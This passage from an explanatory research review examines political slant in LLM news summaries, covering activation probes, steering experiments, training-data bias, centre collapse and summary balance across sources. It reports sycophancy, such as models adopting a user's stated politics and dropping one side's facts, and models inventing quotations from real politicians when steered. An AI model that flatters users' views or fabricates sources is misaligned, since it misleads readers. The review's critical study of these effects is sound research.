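As with the outlets, the articles themselves may differ. A neutral article about gender may contain terms that one side prefers, and those terms make up a larger share of a short text. The judge's instructions may also contribute. They list support for immigration, reproductive rights and LGBTQ+ rights as signs of left-leaning reporting on social issues, and these match the three topics in the table. The listed signs of right-leaning reporting include criticism of pro-choice policies but no position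 on immigration or gender. On those two topics, the judge could therefore rate a summary focused on the rights at stake as left-leaning more easily than it could rate one focused on the objections as right-leaning.

Some of the percentages are also based on few articles. The sample had 310 articles on gender and diversity, so even if all of them were neutral, 14% would be only about 43 articles per browser.

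### Which way do unsupported sentences lean?

If models fill gaps with their own material, that material may favour one side. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with question answering instead of summaries, using 21,727 American political articles from 2012 to 2022, each labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3 wrote one neutral question about the main point of each article. Four small or older models, including Llama 3, then answered each question in a sentence or two, using only the article.

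An automatic checker marked every sentence that the article contradicted or did not support. A classifier then labelled those sentences left or right, leaving out the ones from centrist articles:

| Model | Sentences that were unsupported | Left-leaning share of these | Left-leaning share, right-leaning articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
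| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| All four | about 15% | 67.5% | 63.2% |

For left-leaning articles, the published figures imply a share of about 70%. The unsupported sentences therefore mostly leaned left, whichever side the article was on. This drift amplifies the slant of left-leaning articles and weakens the slant of right-leaning ones.

The size of the effect depends on how often a model adds unsupported sentences. In 1,000 sentences, GPT-4o-mini would write about 78 unsupported ones, roughly 52 leaning left and 26 leaning right, for a left-leaning surplus of 26. DeepSeek's surplus would be about 84. Wang and colleagues did not score whole answers against their source articles, so they can't say how many answers were more partisan than the source.

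The classifier is the weakest part of the study. It had to label every sentence left or right, even one with no political content. It was also trained on the opening sections of articles, and single sentences contain much less information. On a test set with equal numbers of left and right articles, it labelled 53.4% left. Wang and colleagues argue that such a small tilt cannot explain a figure of 67.5%, but the tilt could be larger on single sentences.

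The classifier itself may lean left. In the test, it labelled 77% of left-leaning articles left, compared with 30% of right-leaning ones, a difference of 47 percentage points. For the unsupported sentences, the difference between left-leaning and right-leaning sources was only about 7 points. Either what the models added mostly didn't depend on the article's side, or many of the sentences were politically bland and the classifier labelled them left by default. Running the classifier on the supported sentences from the same answers would help settle this. If it also labelled about two-thirds of those left, the lean would probably come from the classifier.

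Wang and colleagues also found that the models tended to add unsupported material when their predictions of the next token were less certain. They measured this uncertainty as entropy, which in the three open models averaged 0.64 for unsupported sentences and 0.32 for supported ones. With DeepSeek and Llama, unsupported sentences with higher entropy were more likely to lean left, but Mistral showed no clear relationship. Wang and colleagues suspect that the lean comes from the models' training data, but they did not test this.

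## What inside a model produces partisan framing?

Comparing a summary with its source shows whether the slant changed. To find out what in the model changed it, researchers examine the numbers the model computes as it processes the source and generates the summary. They can do this only with open models, which anyone can download and inspect.

### Activations, probes and directions

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. The numbers are called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. The list for the last token of a text carries information about the words before it, because the model uses that list to predict what comes next.

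A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular fact, such as the party of a text's author. Researchers run many labelled texts through the model, record the activations and find a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. Suppose a model had only two activations, and they were (3, 1) for a Republican text and (1, 4) for a Democratic one. A probe with the weights 2 and −1 would score the first text 2×3 − 1 = 5 and the second 2×1 − 4 = −2. On a graph, the weights define the direction from the origin to the point (2, −1), and a text's score shows how far along that direction its activations lie. A direction in activation space is defined the same way, but with thousands of weights instead of two.

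Researchers look for directions because a single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated things. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads many of them across several units.

A probe's success shows only that the model's activations contain the information the probe detects. The model may not use that information when writing, as Nourji (2026) points out in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the text changes.

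### Finding a partisan direction

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, did both with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. The labelled texts were 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. Tam first asked the model to name the party of each tweet's author, and it was right 64.4% of the time.

Tam then trained a probe on each layer and measured its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.70 or less in the first five layers and passed 0.92 at layer 14. At layer 18 it was 0.945, or 0.935 when Tam tested the probe on tweets held back from its training.

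The two parties' average scores at layer 18 were nearly two standard deviations apart. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, a simple cut-off would sort about 83% of the tweets correctly, so the activations seem to hold more information about party than the model's answers show. But the probe, unlike the model, was trained on labelled tweets. It may also have learned to recognise individual politicians, since Tam doesn't mention keeping each author's tweets entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

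Tam trained a sparse autoencoder to see what the direction consists of. This second network rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of 64 "features" from a dictionary of 32,768. Five of the ten features that best separated the parties had clear political content. One responded to attacks on the government over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Republicans. Another responded to voting rights and the defence of democracy, and its top 30 tweets were all by Democrats. A probe that used only the features had an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, so they captured most of the partisan signal.

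### Removing and strengthening the direction

Tam next changed the activations at layer 18 while the model responded to 150 prompts, many of them unfinished sentences such as "Medicare for All would". If *h* is the list of activations and *ω* is the partisan direction, scaled to length 1, the two changes are:

Removal: *h′* = *h* − (*h* · *ω*)*ω*

Strengthening: *h′* = *h* + *αω*

Removal subtracts the part of *h* along the direction. Strengthening pushes the activations towards the Republican side if *α* is positive and towards the Democratic side if negative. The pushes were 15% to 30% of the length of *h*.

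When pushed to the left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American "comprehensive health insurance coverage" and was a fairer and more effective system. When pushed equally far to the right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". It attributed this quote and a prediction that taxes would rise by 20–30% to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. Tam could not find any such statement by Brooks.

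This pair shows two of the three effects that Tam describes, a reversed stance and an invented quotation. The model also made up statements by the public health officials Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky when pushed left, and by the doctors Marc Siegel and Paul Offit when pushed right. The third effect was a change in tone and vocabulary. The model called Bernie Sanders "a champion of the working class" when pushed left and "the radical left" when pushed right.

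The pushes did not always work as intended. When Tam pushed the model to the right on repealing Obamacare, it still argued against repeal. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea that mostly Democrats had supported, the leftward version had Barack Obama condemning the plan and the rightward version argued that it would be constitutional. Tam acknowledges in a companion paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), that strengthening sometimes produced text that leaned the opposite way from what was expected. Tam doesn't report how often each effect occurred across the 150 prompts.

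Removing the direction did not reliably make the text neutral either. The model produced a plain biographical sentence about Sanders, but it described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative argument, and wrote that repealing Obamacare would "lead to a public health crisis", a liberal one. Tam suggests that the remaining slant may be spread throughout the model, lie along other directions, or reappear after layer 18.

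Even with the direction removed, the model invented a newspaper byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley. A small model finishing a sentence may make up sources anyway. The published examples don't include what it wrote without any intervention, so readers can't tell from them how much the interventions added to the fabrication.

### From steering to summaries

Tam's experiment shows that this direction can affect what the model writes, but Tam moved the activations along it deliberately. Tam argues that a model infers its user's politics and adjusts its answers to match (the "mirror" of the title), but did not test whether cues about a user, or summarising a partisan article, move the activations in this way.

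The pushes may also have been much larger than those ordinary text produces. In the companion paper, pushes along the full direction moved the partisan score by 6 to 12 points, while the average scores for Republican and Democratic tweets differed by about 0.17. If those figures are on the same scale, the experiment provides little evidence about the small shifts an article might cause.

A direct test would be to record the score at layer 18 while a model reads a slanted article and writes its summary. If the score moved further from the centre during writing, and removing the direction made the summary less slanted, the direction would be a likely cause of amplification. The results would still need checking on other models, because Tam studied only one, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger and newer models may represent party differently.

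### Politics in other models

Similar directions exist in other models. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three older models to write statements in the voice of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress. They trained probes to predict each politician's position from liberal to conservative, as measured by voting records. The probes read the output of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In each model, predictions from the best head had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with these positions.

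The same probes, without further training, also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets when the models imitated them, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Adding the direction while the models wrote made their essays more liberal or more conservative, though less reliably. The correlation between the amount added and the essay's slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models.

When a model wrote an essay giving both sides of the immigration debate, the probe's score moved towards liberal during the supporters' arguments and towards conservative during the opponents'. A partisan score partway through a summary may therefore mean only that the model is reporting one side's case.

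Nourji repeated the test on politicians with Llama 2 and two newer models, and added a control in which the models only had to spell each politician's name backwards. These are the correlations for the best head:

| Task | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a statement by a US politician | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Spell a US politician's name backwards | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
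| Write a statement by a member of the European Parliament | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Much of the signal was present even when the task was unrelated to politics, so the probes partly detect information the models encode about famous names. That could matter for summaries, since political news is full of such names. Tam's probe partly avoids this problem because it uses tweets instead of their authors' names.

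A direction that works for one task may also fail for another. Zhang (2025) found in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that a liberal–conservative direction carried over to detecting bias but not to simulating how people vote. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left–right axis can mix up separate political ideas.

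### Where the slant could come from

A model has to tell liberal text from conservative text to summarise either, so a partisan direction is not itself a bias. A lean must have another cause, and the main candidates are the text the model learns from, the examples used to train it to follow instructions, and the ratings used to train it to give answers people prefer.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models. Only about one document in 20 in the main training text leaned left or right, but there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, the positions in the data had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models'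 positions.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The main training datasets resembled one another so closely (0.96) that a model's positions would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. To show that the text causes the lean, researchers would have to change the text and retrain the model.

Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers show the model example requests with good answers and it learns to imitate them. In the one model whose tuning data Ceron and colleagues could examine, left-leaning examples outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1, though fewer than 3% of the examples leaned either way. This imbalance fits the experiment by Trhlik and Stenetorp, in which most instruction-tuned models wrote further to the left than models without it.

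Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training, which includes instruction tuning and training on preferences. They described conflicts between two countries and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven models were close to neutral before post-training. Afterwards, six of the seven had shifted in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of China.

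Most of the other shifts were much smaller, and the test concerned countries, not parties. The untuned models may also have had preferences that the questions didn't bring out. Ceron and colleagues found the same political positions before and after tuning, but the positions were weaker and less consistent before. One plausible reading of the two studies is that the training text supplies many of the associations, and post-training determines which ones the model expresses and how firmly.

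In the last stage of training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models trained this way agree most with liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans. If most of the raters were such people, that would explain a left lean.

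Reward models don't fit that explanation well. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven of them with opinion surveys and found that they agreed most with less-educated people from the American South, and less with people whose political views were more extreme. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model's scores depend on the pretrained model it is built on as well as on the raters. In one case, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same ratings. When they scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, while the one built on Google's Gemma favored "Love".

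The best causal evidence comes from Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. They had three models write several answers to each political question, scored the answers on 89 qualities, and trained each model on its highest-scoring answers. When they raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered it for liberal ones, all three models moved to the right, even on topics left out of the training. So rewards can create a political lean, although this doesn't prove they created the one in existing products.

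The lean may also come from developers' goals. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that goals such as harmlessness overlap with progressive ideas about dignity and fairness. This is more an argument about values than a measurement, and a conservative could reply that developers have chosen a progressive definition of harm.

All of these causes would push a model in one direction, which produces drift. Amplification on both sides would need another cause, such as an article's own slant pushing the model further along the partisan direction.

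### The pull towards the centre

Post-training also includes what is often called safety training, which discourages harmful, offensive or one-sided answers and pulls models towards centrist wording. *The Neutral Mask* compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training on 84 prompts. The untuned model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained Instruct model described Medicare for All neutrally, called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments on each side. The Instruct model's partisan scores covered less than a quarter of the untuned model's range.

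*Digital Pantheon* (2026), which trained Gemma 3 to argue for political parties, reports the same habit. Training on partisan examples changed the model's style but not its tendency towards encyclopedic neutrality, so it also had to be trained to avoid neutral answers.

Safety training is a likely cause of centre collapse and may help explain why browser summaries soften slanted articles. But neither study separates it from the rest of post-training, so the neutral tone may also come from training on examples of well-organised, informative answers.

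The same training therefore seems to make models both more left-leaning and more neutral. Tam suggests that the contradiction comes from how the models are tested. Many political tests make a model agree or disagree with a statement, while asking it to finish a sentence lets it present both sides. That can't be the full explanation, because Trhlik and Stenetorp let their models write whole articles and most of the tuned ones still moved left.

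Tam also argues that post-training cuts the link between the partisan direction and the text, but it may only weaken that link. When Tam pushed both versions of the model along the feature for attacks on the Biden administration, the untuned model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing them neutrally. However, *The Amplifying Mirror* had already reported that pushing the Instruct model along the full direction changed its stance. Pushing along the single feature moved the partisan score by 1.46 points, while an equally strong push along the full direction moved it by 12.

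The five political features were inactive in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts, but those prompts were short and few contained partisan language. Tam had found the features by running politicians' tweets through the same model, so partisan text does activate them. A partisan article might also activate them, but nobody has tested whether their activation would change the summary.

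## Does a model exaggerate when it is given a side?

Tam made a model write partisan text by changing its activations, but a user can just ask for a partisan summary. A model may also take a side without being asked, in response to a partisan text or something the user has said. A slanted summary is a fault only if the user didn't ask for one, so the two situations need separate tests.

### Asking for a partisan summary

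Kennedy and colleagues tested nine models as judges of slant and also had them write summaries. They took 1,000 articles, split evenly between AllSides' left, centre and right labels. For each article, they asked for four summaries of about 100 tokens: one faithful to the article, one centrist, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine models, then labelled each summary left, centre or right without seeing the article.

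This table gives the share of summaries that received the label the prompt had asked for:

| Model | Left prompt | Centrist prompt | Right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72% | 94% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 91% | 7% |
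| Phi-4 mini | 17% | 91% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12% | 89% | 7% |

When a model failed to write for the side it was given, the judge usually labelled the summary centre and rarely the opposite side. This is centre collapse in writing, and it was almost total in the weakest models. When Kennedy and colleagues asked Qwen for left-leaning summaries, only 12% leaned left, although a third of the articles already did. The older models that Vijay and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, as classifiers could barely tell their partisan summaries from their default ones.

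Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training causes the collapse and that Grok 4 escapes it because its developer, xAI, tries to avoid refusals on controversial subjects, but they did not test this. The smallest models collapsed the most, so limited ability may matter too. It can't be the whole explanation, because Ministral scored 72% on the left prompt and Qwen scored 12%, though both have 14 billion parameters.

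The judge probably contributed to the collapse as well. In the rating test, Gemini 3 Pro labelled too many articles centrist, so it may have missed the slant in some summaries, and another judge might have found less collapse. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* compared five judge models on 10,000 episodes, and Grok-4.1-fast tended to give more extreme scores than GPT-4o at both ends of the scale. The main differences between channels were the same with every judge, which suggests that rankings are more reliable than any single percentage.

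### The weaker results on the right

All nine models did better with the left prompt than with the right one. The gap was 12 percentage points for Grok 4, 23 for Claude, 28 for GPT-5 and 55 for Ministral. Trhlik and Stenetorp found much the same in older models, most of which moved only as far as the centre when asked for right-wing news. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* cites earlier research in which prompts meant to elicit conservative views often produced left-leaning answers.

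If the judge recognised left-wing framing more easily than right-wing framing, it would produce a gap like this even if the summaries were equally slanted. That bias would not explain why the gap is more than four times as large for Ministral as for Grok, because the same judge scored both.

A different test of the same generation of models gave more reassuring results. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and checks whether it handles them differently. According to Fortune (2025), Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and GPT-5 scored 89%. Both tests may be accurate, because a model can accept a conservative request as readily as a liberal one and still write a milder text for the conservative one.

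### Are the requested summaries exaggerated?

Kennedy and colleagues remark that the steered summaries are more biased than articles written by people, though their evidence is indirect. The judge's labels matched the requested side for 83% to 95% of Grok's partisan summaries, but matched the original article's label for only 44% of its faithful summaries. They infer that the original articles lean less obviously than text a model was told to slant.

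That is plausible, but 44% is less of a failure than it looks. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa on full articles was 0.205, which means it agreed with AllSides about 47% of the time, given three equally common labels. So even a perfectly faithful summary would often have received the "wrong" label.

With only three labels, the test also can't measure how far a summary moved. The results do show that a model can introduce a slant on request. Only 47 of Grok's 1,000 left-prompted summaries weren't labeled left-leaning, so even if all 47 were of centrist articles, about 286 of the roughly 333 centrist articles received a left-leaning summary.

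Whether Grok went further than the user wanted is a separate question. A request for a "left" summary doesn't specify how far left, and a human writer given the same instruction might produce something just as one-sided. To measure exaggeration, researchers would need to compare Grok's summaries with partisan summaries people wrote from the same instructions.

Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones. The tests of newer models described below mostly concern slant that nobody requested.

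### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the views of the person or text it is responding to. The usual explanation, given in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), is that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones, so the model learns to agree.

A sycophantic model that shifts every summary slightly towards the reader's side would amplify some articles and soften others. For a conservative reader, it would make right-leaning articles more extreme and left-leaning ones less so. If 80% of the slanted articles a person reads come from their own side, the model would amplify four articles for every one it softens. The overall effect therefore depends on people's reading habits as well as on the model.

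A model that was sycophantic towards the article would amplify its slant, whichever side the article took and whoever was reading. The browser audit suggests that this is uncommon in default summaries, since the browsers softened partisan articles far more often than they made neutral ones more partisan. But the audit did not test sycophancy towards the reader, because nobody told the assistant their own views.

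Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of telling it. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items, invented so that each contained evidence for both sides. One item reported that stricter air-quality rules had brought a 22% rise in new renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. Some prompts added a user's opinion, some a description of the user's political group, and some both. Three judge models then checked each answer for several kinds of bias:

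| What the prompt included | Treats one side as the only defensible one | Omits one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| News item only | 18% | 9% |
| Item and political group | 30% | 20% |
| Item and opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Item, group and opinion | 49% | 39% |

When users stated an opinion, models left out one side's case three times as often. Such omissions are one of the main ways a summary becomes partisan. Naming the user's political group had a smaller effect on these measures but still moved all 13 models towards the position they associated with that group. The models that responded most to a group label tended to respond least to a stated opinion, and one of them, Kimi K2.5, moved away from the user's opinion.

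The prompt called for an opinion on the news, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for summaries. The judges' scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on 100 answers). The experiment is still the closest of these tests to a summary, because the news item stayed the same while the user changed.

### Partisan wording and premises

The wording of a question can shift a model's answer toward one side even when the user states no opinion. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models included GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On a five-point scale, answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points, always in the direction of the wording. The gap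 was 1.14 points for questions built on partisan premises, such as pressure on public services or immigrants' contribution to growth.

Changing the terms reversed which side the three commercial models supported in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 16.9% for the seven open models. But partisan premises still moved the commercial models' free-text answers by 0.70 to 1.79 points. Some of that movement may come from answering the question as asked, since a reply to a question about strained hospitals will naturally discuss them.

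A partisan article is full of such terms and premises, so these results give a reason to expect some amplification. They don't demonstrate it, because the models were answering questions without a source text to summarize.

Wording from one side also moved the answers further from those given to neutral survey questions (0.74 points) than wording from the other side did (0.23). The larger shift was towards the side that the models also favoured when told that the user was liberal. OpenAI reported a similar pattern in 2025 after testing its models on about 500 questions, with five political slants for each of 100 topics. GPT-5 stayed close to neutral on mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias, partly because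 people seldom ask such questions. That estimate relies on grading by a GPT-5 model and doesn't give a separate rate for people who paste in a partisan article.

### Sycophancy differs between products

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers. The scripted user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position that matched each user's side. Google's Gemma declined to take a position with any user. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, but it did not adopt their views. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

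All six systems agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that the systems are capable of agreeing and that their restraint on politics is a policy. Developers can change that policy. Grok 3 accommodated both sides on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. A finding about sycophancy in one product may therefore not hold for its next version or for other products.

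### Reddit after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* makes the boldest claim about sycophancy and polarisation. It covers 6.9 million posts and comments in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It reports that after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, while hostility and toxicity fell.

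The researchers could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they estimated its use from four signs: longer comments, more passive verbs, wording that an older model (GPT-2) could easily predict, and a low score from a detector that estimates the probability that a person wrote the text. They classed the 30% of comments with the lowest detector scores as AI-assisted.

They then compared replies with the posts they answered. Replies classed as AI-assisted moved further from the writer's usual slant towards the post's side than other replies did. For example, liberals' AI-assisted replies were more liberal than usual when answering a liberal post and more moderate when answering a conservative one. The first effect was stronger, and people on social media mostly talk to their own side, so the researchers concluded that sycophancy had polarised the forum overall.

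The classification is doubtful, however. The detector gave the average comment a 29% chance of being human, although most of the comments predate ChatGPT. The researchers' example of an AI-assisted comment, which its author said came from ChatGPT, scored 0.13. A quarter of comments scored below 0.009 and half below 0.165, so the 30% rule would probably have classified that example as human.

Comments classed as AI-assisted were also longer, which gave them more room to repeat the subject of the post. The study measured slant by counting phrases such as "gun violence" (Democratic) and "gas prices" (Republican), so some of the similarity in slant between posts and replies may reflect a shared topic rather than a shared opinion. The phrase count's highest correlation with any of seven other classifiers was about 0.03, which is close to zero.

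### Did the forum really polarise?

The researchers compared the change in slant after 30 November 2022 with the change after the same date a year earlier. Negative numbers are moves to the left:

| Authors | Change in 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed | Change in 2022–23, when it was released | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

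In the year of ChatGPT's release, neither group moved much. Almost all of the estimated effect comes from the earlier year, when both groups moved towards the centre. The researchers acknowledge that they measured a departure from that earlier pattern rather than the groups moving apart in absolute terms, but the earlier pattern has a simpler explanation.

The researchers had sorted authors into liberals and conservatives by their comments from June through November 2021. An author with no real leaning who happened to write about gun violence several times that autumn would count as liberal. Over the winter, the author's average would return to normal, which would look like a move to the right. Authors wrongly classed as conservative would seem to move left. This effect, called regression to the mean, had ended by autumn 2022, so subtracting the first year's change from the second's would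 make the forum seem to polarise even if ChatGPT had no effect.

The study's checks fit this explanation. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, they found an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction (+0.0033 for liberals and −0.0030 for conservatives). They took this as evidence that the forum had not already been polarising, but regression to the mean would also produce this result.

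The estimated effect was nearly four times as large among people who commented less often. The researchers attribute this to heavier use of ChatGPT, because these people's comments had become longer and less human-looking than the earlier year's pattern would predict. But in the year ChatGPT was released, their comments hardly changed in length, and the detector rated them slightly more human. Averages based on few comments are also less stable, so regression to the mean affects these people most.

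The effect, a shift of 0.003, is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of comments' slant. The researchers equate it with moving a median author into the most extreme 30% of their own side, which is easy to misread as a large change. At least half of all comments scored at or very near zero, so a tiny shift is enough to overtake many of them.

The fall in hostility is more credible because it did occur in the year of the release, but it was small. The fall in toxicity was significant only at the lenient 10% level across individual comments, though it passed the stricter 5% level when the researchers averaged each author's comments by day. Hostility also fell in comments classed as human-written. The researchers suggest that people had adapted to a politer forum, but the midterm elections had ended three weeks before ChatGPT came out, which may have calmed the forum regardless of ChatGPT.

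### Calm text can still be partisan

Even if the Reddit study did not show that ChatGPT polarised the forum, its distinction between ideological extremity and hostility matters for measuring amplification. A model trained to be polite may remove insults but keep, or even strengthen, the argument. A summary of the invented article about a rent cap might read, "The 4% cap will reduce construction by 5% and lead landlords to leave the market." A toxicity detector would not flag that sentence, even though it omits the budget office's doubts and the whole case for the cap.

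Anger also seems easier to remove than slant. In the browser audit, Comet was about twice as likely to calm an angry article as to soften a slanted one, and Edge and Chrome showed similar gaps. Measuring only anger would have greatly overstated how much all three browsers moderated the news.

According to *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), rewriting partisan news with a language model made people on the other side more receptive to it when the model changed the framing, but not when it only softened the language.

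## What happens when many sources are summarised together?

A browser's summary button works on one article, but chatbots that answer questions about the news often use several, as do tools that merge different outlets' coverage of an event. Summarising several articles together involves choosing how much space to give each side, as well as which points to keep and how to word them.

Suppose a model receives ten opinion passages of equal length about the rent cap. Six support it and score −1 each (left), and four oppose it and score +1 each (right). The average is (6 × −1 + 4 × 1) / 10 = −0.2, which is slightly left. The model then writes a 200-word summary that gives 180 words to the supporters' case and 20 to the opponents'. Weighted by space, the summary scores 0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. That is four times as far from the centre as the sources' average, even if every sentence is accurate,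 attributed and no more strongly worded than the passage it came from.

| Text | Space for supporters | Space for opponents | Score | Change in extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten passages | 60% | 40% | −0.2 | – |
| Lopsided summary | 90% | 10% | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Proportional summary | 60% | 40% | −0.2 | 0 |
| Equal summary | 50% | 50% | 0 | −0.2 |

The last two rows show two ideas of fairness. A proportional summary keeps the balance of its sources, as a neutral paraphrase should, while an equal one evens it out. But a proportional summary is only as fair as the set of passages it draws on. If three of the six supporting passages are copies of one newspaper column, it will count that column three times.

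### Equal input from left, centre and right

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested how 13 open models divide the space in a summary among left, centre and right sources. They grouped 742 news articles into 181 events, each covered by at least one outlet of each leaning, as rated by AllSides. The models came from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, and each wrote a summary combining all the articles about an event.

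For one test, the researchers used only sets with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles. A model that kept this balance would give each about a third of the summary. According to the classifier that scored the summaries, none did:

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 18% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% |
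| Llama 3 1B | 31% | 20% | 50% |
| Llama 3 3B | 37% | 6% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 46% | 6% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% |

All four Llama models gave the right about half the space or more, and so did every Gemma model except the smallest. Size made little difference among the Llama models. The smallest Qwen model leaned left, the next three were nearly even, and the largest leaned right.

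Ten of the 13 models favoured the right over the left. This is odd because Trhlik and Stenetorp found that most instruction-tuned models write left-leaning text. Models may lean differently when they merge articles than when they write them, or the classifier may label this kind of text as right-leaning too often.

The centre's tiny share is also suspicious. Huang and colleagues interpret it as a polarising tendency shared by all the models, possibly from their training data or from the task of summarising. But they labelled the articles by outlet and used a classifier to label the summaries. If the classifier seldom assigns the label "centre", every model will seem to underrepresent the centre. Running the classifier on the original articles would show whether this is happening. The differences between models are more trustworthy, because the same classifier scored them all.

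Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of fairness across the full set of events. The equality gap is the largest side's share of the sentences minus the smallest side's, so the lopsided rent-cap summary would have a gap of 80 percentage points. The models' average gaps ranged from 48 to 61 points. Some of this gap is unavoidable in a short text. If 15 sentences received the three labels at random, the gap would average about 25 points.

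The other measure compares the mix of labels in the summary with the mix in the sources. The researchers treated the classifier's confidence in each label as that side's share of the text, but the two can differ. If a summary gives the left 60% of its space, the classifier might label the whole text left-leaning with 90% confidence. A summary that exactly matched the mix in its sources would then look lopsided.

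The paper's title refers to its conclusion that medium-sized models are the fairest, but the detailed scores are more mixed. Gemma's 12B model had the smallest equality gap in its family, but it also strayed furthest from the mix of its sources. The smallest Llama model and the largest Qwen model had the narrowest gaps in their families.

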